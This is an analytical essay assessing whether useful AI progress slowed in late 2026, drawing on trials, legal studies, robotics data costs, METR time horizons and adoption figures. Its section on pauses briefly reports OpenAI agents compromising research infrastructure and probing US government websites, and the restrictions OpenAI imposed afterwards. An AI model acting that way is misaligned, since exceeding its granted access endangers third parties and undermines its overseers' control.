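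Rentosertib is a harder test because AI chose the target too. In a 71-patient Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the trial had four groups, so each average comes from only about 18 people, and it was designed mainly to test safety. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico then skipped the usual larger Phase 2b trial in China. This saves time but leaves more uncertainty for Phase 3.

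Other evidence is less encouraging. Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren't buying It* reports that the drug company Vertex has had about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds, and that its executive chairman says none of them produced a working drug. According to the same article, the FDA hasn't yet approved a drug from any company founded around AI. Success rates can also miss drugs that companies drop before a trial shows whether they work. The AI drug company Recursion shelved three drugs to cut costs after a merger, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025).

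### Can a simulated patient replace a real one?

Some companies hope to predict a trial's result before running it. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, simulates patients who match a trial's entry rules and gives them a model of the drug. In July 2026 it sent Reuters its forecasts for several important trials. Five of the first six were right, including the failure of a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy that investors had expected to succeed. Coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11 per cent of the time, so the record is promising but far from conclusive. A few dozen more forecasts, all published in advance, would be a much better test.

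Michael Levitt, who shared a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemical systems, told a conference in Shanghai that good models exist for atoms and proteins but not for people. But he also said he wouldn't be surprised if Phase 3 trial results were predictable within five years. Simulating a whole patient is far harder than simulating a robot on an obstacle course, and even the robot simulator needed corrections from real runs.

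Teslo argues that human data is irreplaceable, and that trials produce exactly the kind of data that would train better models. A trial result is therefore both a sign-off for one drug and training data for models that work on the next. But it isn't human feedback in 827a's sense, because nobody's judgement can replace observing what happens in the patient's lungs. Drug development is limited mainly by physical time and by the number of trials that hospitals can run, so more expert ratings would not make rentosertib's results arrive any sooner.

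### Medicine and radiology

Doctors have adopted AI fastest for work they can check immediately. R&D World reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found doctors in some health systems spent up to 83 per cent less time writing notes when a tool drafted them from the conversation with the patient. Having just seen the patient, the doctor can correct any mistakes in the note. Mistakes in diagnosis or treatment may take months to appear, and the evidence is weakest here because few clinical AI studies use real patient data.

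MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, shows what better evidence requires. Two radiologists normally read every scan. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which software rated each scan's risk. The software sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. With the software, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal procedure.

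Some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm, so the trial also counted cancers that appeared between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse. The women joined in 2021 and 2022, and this result came out in January 2026, when the software was several years old. When models change every few months and trial results take years, doctors will always be reading evidence about an old version.

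Radiology also has plenty of training data. Hospitals store scans with the radiologists' reports, and in 2017 the US National Institutes of Health released more than 100,000 labelled chest X-rays. Yet US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Deena Mousa's article in the magazine Works in Progress. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better.

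Mousa's article gives several reasons. Many products look for one condition in one kind of scan, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover a radiologist's work. Regulators have cleared most of these products to assist a radiologist rather than work alone. If a radiologist misses a tumour, it's clear who is responsible, but a hospital that let software sign the report would have to agree with its insurer and the manufacturer on who pays for a mistake.

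Radiologists also do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a study in which reading took up 36 per cent of their time, and the rest went on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. By Amdahl's law, instant reading would make a radiologist only about 1.6 times as productive. Legal responsibility and the organisation of hospital work are therefore tighter limits than human feedback. Better models would still help, because a product that reliably read every kind of scan in every hospital would make the rules easier to change.

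### Legal work

Several controlled experiments have tested AI in legal work, most of them with students. In an early one, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave some law students GPT-4 and graded everyone's work without knowing who had used it. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz and other colleagues later tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*: Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources before it answers, and o1-preview, a general OpenAI model from 2024 that works through a problem in steps. Both improved the quality of the work as well as its speed. In five of six tasks, productivity rose by about 38 to 115 per cent with Vincent and 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview.

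The contrast between the two experiments counts against 827a. OpenAI had promoted o1-preview mainly for its gains in mathematics, science and code, but it also helped with legal analysis, which no program can mark. The comparison is loose because the tasks and students differed, but it suggests that lawyers can benefit from a better general model without waiting for a specialised one trained on feedback from law firms.

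Errors limit how far lawyers can rely on AI tools. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students using Vincent had about as many invented facts or sources in their work as students without AI, whereas o1-preview introduced new ones. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who signs a document is responsible for everything in it, and so still has to check every citation even if the tool is right 98 per cent of the time.

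That checking can use up the time saved. Suppose a memo cites 30 cases. A lawyer who chose the cases has already read them, but a lawyer who got them from a model has to open each one. At ten minutes a case, that takes five hours, which may be longer than writing the memo. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by one of the researchers behind the newer experiment, says that correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing it directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers, but argues that the evidence is now turning in AI's favour. Tools that link each claim to the exact passage in a judgment should shorten the check.

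Law firms also worry about confidentiality. Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that many firms remain reluctant to use AI because of the risks. He has always thought the biggest risk is cognitive decline, in which lawyers who rely on AI may get worse at legal reasoning. If he's right, firms could eventually have fewer people able to check the models' work or provide expert feedback for training.

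Human feedback matters more in law than in radiology or drug development. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that AI tools could match lawyers' drafts, but the lawyers were clearly better at tasks that needed commercial judgement and an understanding of context. Much of that judgement goes into emails and calls that firms keep private, so developers have little of it to train on. Responsibility for errors seems to limit AI's usefulness in routine drafting more than a shortage of feedback does. The shortage probably matters more for advice on whether to accept a deal, and 827a's argument fits that work fairly well.

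### Why robots need demonstrations

Robotics companies have to make many of their training recordings themselves. A language model can learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but almost nobody had a reason to record how hard their fingers press on a wet glass. Videos show the movement but not the forces. Simulators help with walking, but they are often too inaccurate for handling objects.

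In teleoperation, the usual method of collecting demonstrations, a person steers the robot while software records the camera images and joint movements. The model then learns to produce similar movements from similar images. The work can't go faster than real time, and it is tiring. Robotics Center, which offers figures for companies planning such projects, puts the practical limit with a headset at three to four hours a day. Its *Why Cost Transparency Matters* tells companies to expect 20 to 40 per cent of demonstrations of a new task to fail quality checks.

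If an operator records 20 demonstrations an hour and 30 per cent fail, collecting 10,000 usable ones takes about 714 hours. Essentials of EAI Research's *Data Collection for Embodied AI* puts the cost of an hour on a real robot at $10 to $100, but doesn't explain how it got that range. That makes the total roughly $7,000 to $71,000. One operator would need about 200 working days, but ten operators with ten robots could finish in a month.

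Companies already collect data on a much larger scale. Physical Intelligence used 10,000 hours of demonstrations to train its PI0 model, according to Label Studio. AgiBot employs 200 operators at a site in Shanghai that runs 17 hours a day. Live in the Future estimates their wages at $5.3 million a year, but that assumes every operator works all 17 hours. If they work eight-hour days at the same assumed $6 an hour, wages come to about $2.5 million. An AI developer that can consider spending a billion dollars on practice environments could afford hundreds of such sites.

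Developers have also found ways to collect training data with fewer robots. *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* describes GEN-1, a model that Generalist AI released in April 2026. Generalist trained the base model on roughly 500,000 hours of recordings from people wearing cheap devices during ordinary activities. The model then needed only about one hour of robot data for each new task. If 1,000 people recorded for eight hours a day, they could produce 500,000 hours of recordings in 63 days.

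A shortage of training material holds models back most directly in robotics, so robotics gives premise 4 its best support. But robots mostly lack demonstrations rather than customers' approval. Companies can also get demonstrations faster by paying more people to record themselves, so the rate of supply isn't fixed.

Robots already at work could add to the supply of human feedback. Sacra's *Foundation RaaS Data Strategy* describes a company that plans to put robots in factories and have a person take over remotely whenever one gets stuck. Each takeover keeps the production line moving and gives the model a correction to learn from. If this works, more robots will produce more corrections, which should make the robots good enough for more factories.

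Factories will also want proof that a robot is reliable. To be 95 per cent confident that it drops fewer than one part in 1,000, a factory needs about 3,000 consecutive attempts without a drop. At three minutes each, that takes one robot 150 hours, or ten robots 15 hours. Drug companies can't save time this way, because giving a hundred patients rentosertib for three days each wouldn't show its effect over a year.

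## Did useful progress slow in late 2026?

The first results of rentosertib's final trial aren't due until December 2029, but 827a expected useful progress to slow and "become more linear" in the fourth quarter of 2026. By the end of November, two-thirds of that quarter had passed, and several organisations had published measurements that bear on the forecast. The same progress can look like a straight line or a steep curve depending on the chart's scale, so the scale partly determines how to read these measurements.

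### What does "linear" mean?

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two estimates of how fast the best models' scores on the index are rising. Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025, using an internal version of the index on which its own models score higher than on the original. The index follows a straight line at roughly 15 points a year.

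Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, passes on a rule of thumb for converting index points into time horizons. Among the models METR had tested, about five extra points went with a doubling of the task length that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Fifteen points a year is then three doublings, or an eightfold increase:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
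| Index points gained | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Task length at 80% success | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours |

Frontier progress was therefore linear on one scale and exponential on another long before 827a's date. AI ability has no scale on which each unit always means the same improvement, the way each degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that without such a scale, nobody can say whether AI is "hitting the wall".

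Useful progress at least has natural units, such as hours saved or money earned, but these needn't grow at the same rate as the time horizon. An office might spend equal amounts of time on tasks of 15 to 30 minutes, 30 to 60 minutes, and so on up to 128 hours. Each doubling of the horizon would then let a model do the same amount of extra work. The horizon grows eightfold, or three doublings, every year, so the share of the office's work that a model can do would rise by a third of the total each year. Useful progress would be linear even with no shortage of human feedback.

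### The frontier has kept its pace

METR's November update, which found models weak on tasks that needed judgement, also extended the time-horizon trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the length of tasks frontier models can complete still doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

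*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, suggests that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR estimates each task's length by averaging the times of the people who completed it, and treats that average as exact. When the reanalysis allowed for people who failed and for tasks that few or no people completed, the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. But an error as large as the usual difference between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of one 40-hour week could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its fastest people. If it had, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be understating recent growth.

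The trend has also lasted longer than some observers expected. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If RL uses 2 per cent of the budget, a tenfold increase in RL requires 18 per cent more computing in total. If it uses half, the same increase requires 5.5 times as much computing in total. The November trend is still tenfold a year, but METR has changed its tasks since January, so the January and November figures aren't strictly comparable.

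Inside Anthropic, progress seems to have sped up. METR's staff had access to the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and the blogger Zvi quotes their report at length. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or ideas would hold the company back over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident.

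Outsiders can't check much of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Infobae, METR warned that the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The public record matters more for a forecast about useful progress, because customers can use only public models.

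METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though this estimate is very uncertain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training runs didn't start growing faster, but Anthropic may have spent more on staff, experiments and practice tasks, so both accounts could be partly right. If spending explains most of the acceleration, the acceleration should fade when spending grows more slowly.

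None of this contradicts 827a, who expected frontier models to keep improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but all three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

OpenAI's figures on pretraining are harder to reconcile with the forecast. The company published a graph of its models' log-perplexity, the loss $L$ in the Chinchilla formula, measured before any post-training. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that period came from post-training. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has improved a great deal. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that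 the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

If the change is real, it matters because pretraining doesn't require a way to check the model's answers. A model that gets better at predicting leases and eulogies as well as code should improve more evenly across kinds of work than one that has only had more practice on tests. The change might also help explain the quick gains on GDPval's office documents.

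Better prediction doesn't guarantee a more useful product, though. In *AI #197*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". 827a makes a similar complaint about the successors to Claude Opus 4.6. But Zvi mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5, one of those successors, so his experience is weak evidence that useful progress stopped with Opus 4.6.

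### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

The most detailed evidence about real work comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI reported on 18 November that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents successfully answered 72 per cent of technical questions and were even more reliable at monitoring training runs. But they succeeded in only 29 per cent of attempts to build environments for training and testing models, so people still have to do much of that work.

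Some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave agents as the models improved, OpenAI warns. If they learned to give agents more monitoring work and less work on code for serving models, where agents succeed only 25 per cent of the time, the average success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

This probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Even if every task in March had been of the kind where agents now succeed 25 per cent of the time, October's agents would have beaten March's 23 per cent. The comparison is rough because the figures by type mix tasks of different lengths. The change in delegation may also have lowered the success rate, since OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level work. OpenAI could settle this by running October's agents on a random sample of March's tasks.

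Naam reads the same company's data much less favourably. He estimates that the length of task models can complete with 80 per cent success is only about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

Both descriptions can be true because they refer to different points on the same curve. METR and others often assume that the chance of success falls with task length $t$ as

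$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $h$ is the length at which agents succeed half the time, and $k$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at 80 per cent success is $h/4^{1/k}$. Two success rates are just enough to work out $h$ and $k$. The table below does this for March and October, and treats the two groups of tasks as if they all took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are the midpoints on a scale of doublings.

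| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Steepness $k$ | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this reading, the length of task that agents complete with 50 per cent success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the length they complete with 80 per cent success hardly grew. Agents got much better at long tasks but still fail about one short task in five.

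The second result is fragile because it extends the curve well below two hours. If the true October rate for the longer tasks were two percentage points above or below 35 per cent, the length at 80 per cent success could be anywhere from about 10 to 24 minutes, so the close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck.

Some tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a researcher's ambiguous or impossible request, or a broken tool. If this happens in one task in ten, an agent has to succeed at 89 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. A better model can complete many more long tasks and still make little progress towards that target. Naam tried to allow for such failures, but his adjustment is necessarily uncertain.

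### Is a success rate of 46 per cent useful?

Whether 46 per cent is useful depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task would take a person $T$ hours, an agent succeeds with probability $p$, and the person needs $c$ hours to check its work. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. The average time saved is

$$pT - c$$

On a three-hour task that takes half an hour to check, AI saved a person about 11 minutes at March's success rate of 23 per cent, and saves about 53 minutes at October's 46 per cent. The time saved grew almost fivefold while the success rate doubled. If the same task takes an hour and a half to check, the person loses about seven minutes even at October's rate.

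This gives checkable work a second advantage, apart from training. With the same model and success rate, a programmer who can run tests saves nearly an hour, while a lawyer who has to read every cited case saves nothing. It also makes Naam's 80 per cent standard too strict for some work and too lenient for other work. A researcher who can see at a glance whether a chart is right can use a less reliable agent than that, but a hospital would need a far more reliable one.

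The formula leaves out the middle case where the person corrects the agent along the way. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work the agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

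OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. In a small poll described in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The question was hypothetical and concerned their own employer's product, but their answers are closer to a measure of usefulness than a benchmark score is. The poll suggests large gains since 2024 in one unusually well-suited workplace, but it can't show whether those gains slowed in October.

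### Customers, revenue and profit

Outside the AI companies, adoption is growing steadily but not very fast. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a point a month, half of US firms would be using AI in a little under five years. The survey counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one firm each, so it is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

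Larger firms are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on profit was flat at 37 per cent. This is the best single figure for the view that better models haven't brought wider benefits, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. A firm that saved $10,000 last year and $10 million this year counts the same in both years.

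Revenue, however, suggests that AI kept getting more useful. In September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. A press report from mid-August had put it at more than $40 billion. That would be an extraordinary rise in about seven weeks, and the two reports may define revenue differently. Even the lower figure is about twice the $20 billion that OpenAI reported for 2025. Customers seldom pay twice as much for something they find no more useful, although some of this is experimental spending that firms may later cut.

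People also use the products more as they get to know them. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports OpenAI's claim that it serves more than a billion people a week and 2.5 million businesses. Six months after opening an account, customers use the products about 50 per cent more each day than in their first month, and try twice as many kinds of task. If OpenAI left out people who had stopped using their accounts, these figures would overstate the growth in use.

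Heavy users seem to be pulling away from everyone else, as the slow-adoption reading predicted. The clearest evidence is agent use among OpenAI's own researchers. In September, a researcher at the 90th percentile used about $11,000 of agent time a day at list prices, roughly 7 times the median of about $1,500. In October, the 90th percentile was $23,000, nearly 10 times the median of $2,400. These researchers have the same models and the same employer, so differences in access can't explain the gap. However, the figures don't measure what they achieved with the agent time.

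### Costs before benefits

Flat profits don't necessarily mean that AI is useless to firms. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes a common pattern in which a new technology first seems to lower productivity and later raises it.

A hypothetical firm of 100 people produces 100 units a year. In the first year, ten of them stop their normal work to tidy the firm's records, write instructions for AI agents and train their colleagues. Output falls to 90, so productivity appears to drop by 10 per cent. The ten have built a better way of working, which is valuable, but neither the firm's accounts nor national statistics count it as output. In the third year the ten are back at their usual jobs and everyone produces 20 per cent more, so output is 120. A plot of productivity over time dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

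The effect can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 per cent higher if official figures had counted the hidden investments that went with computers and software.

AI agents can also be expensive to run. At list prices, using as much agent time as the median OpenAI researcher did in October would cost about $528,000 per person over 220 working days. Few firms will spend that much, but any that came close would need very large gains to increase their profits.

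McKinsey's flat 37 per cent is consistent with the first part of a J-curve, but equally consistent with AI doing nothing for the other 63 per cent. McKinsey could distinguish between these explanations by following the same firms for several years. If the J-curve is right, firms that reorganised early should report higher profits sooner than firms that reorganised late.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect useful progress to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. New methods can come quickly while changes in how people work take decades. When factories first got electricity, many replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, and only after factories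 had rebuilt their floors around small motors on individual machines.

They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In a US survey from August 2024, 40 per cent of adults had used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are too old to describe 2026, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it still applies to OpenAI's billion weekly users. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor wasn't surprised that METR's update found models weak on open-ended tasks.

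Better models alone may not speed up adoption. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for the length of task a model can complete won't by itself persuade companies to let AI take over. A manager who has to answer for the result wants to know how the model fails, and a record measured at a 50 per cent success rate doesn't help much with that.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore agree with 827a that useful progress will be much slower than progress on benchmarks, but their reason is that firms change slowly whether or not anyone rates a model's answers. Their account doesn't explain a change of pace in late 2026, since organisations were just as slow to change in 2025.

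### If the models stopped improving

Slow adoption can also be a reason to expect useful progress to continue. If most firms use only a small part of what today's models can do, they could keep getting more from those models for years, even if nobody released a better one.

If the share of US firms using AI doubled from 22 to 44 per cent and new users benefited as much as existing ones, the total benefit would double even if the models didn't change. Existing users would also benefit more as they found more uses for AI, which OpenAI's customers seem to do within their first six months. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fast in the middle and slowly again at the end. On such a curve, the fastest growth is still to come at 22 per cent adoption.

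Even if useful progress did become linear, as 827a predicts, the cause could be firms adopting AI at a steady rate, because the middle of an adoption S-curve is also nearly straight.

This argument has limits. The first firms to adopt AI are probably those with the most to gain, so later ones may benefit less. Unused ability also exists only where models are already good enough. A law firm that has never tried AI for routine drafting could benefit from today's models, but a factory can't use a robot that keeps dropping parts. Progress in robotics, commercial judgement and anything else that models still do badly would stop if the models stopped improving.

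### Pauses, withheld models and a short quarter

Anyone who finds a slowdown in late 2026 will have to rule out the simpler explanation that AI companies slowed down on purpose. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with new restrictions. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

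The Associated Press reported later that month that OpenAI had again paused training its latest models, after agents probed US government websites. Reuters then relayed a report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of its behaviour in safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November.

Restrictions on one model don't necessarily stop research. When OpenAI confined Astra to more secure systems on 7 August, researchers mostly switched to other models. Over the next week, the computing used for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but the computing used for RL on other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the loss. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the computing OpenAI analysed, and the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

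A withheld release is a harder case for testing the forecast. The company's best model keeps improving in the laboratory while customers still use the old one. From the outside, this looks just like 827a's prediction that frontier models will improve while useful progress lags, but the lag has nothing to do with human feedback.

Comparing different kinds of work would help to separate these explanations. Withholding a model deprives customers of better code and better contracts, so useful progress should slow in both. If human feedback is scarce, contracts should fall behind while code keeps improving. A pause in RL would probably slow progress in code the most, because code depends most on RL.

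Three months is also too short a time for most of the available measures. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's original test suite put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would take more than a year to grow from 5 hours to 66. In a single quarter, it would grow about 1.8-fold at that pace and 1.3-fold at half that pace. METR has since added longer tasks, which should narrow the interval, but the time horizon still measures frontier ability rather than usefulness.

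Measures of usefulness are even less precise, and a change from exponential to linear growth is very hard to see at first. Suppose usefulness stands at 100 and has been doubling every year. After one quarter, it would reach 118.9 if it kept doubling every year, or 117.3 if it grew linearly at its current rate. No survey of firms could detect that difference. After two years, the figures would be 400 and 239, which even a crude survey should be able to tell apart.
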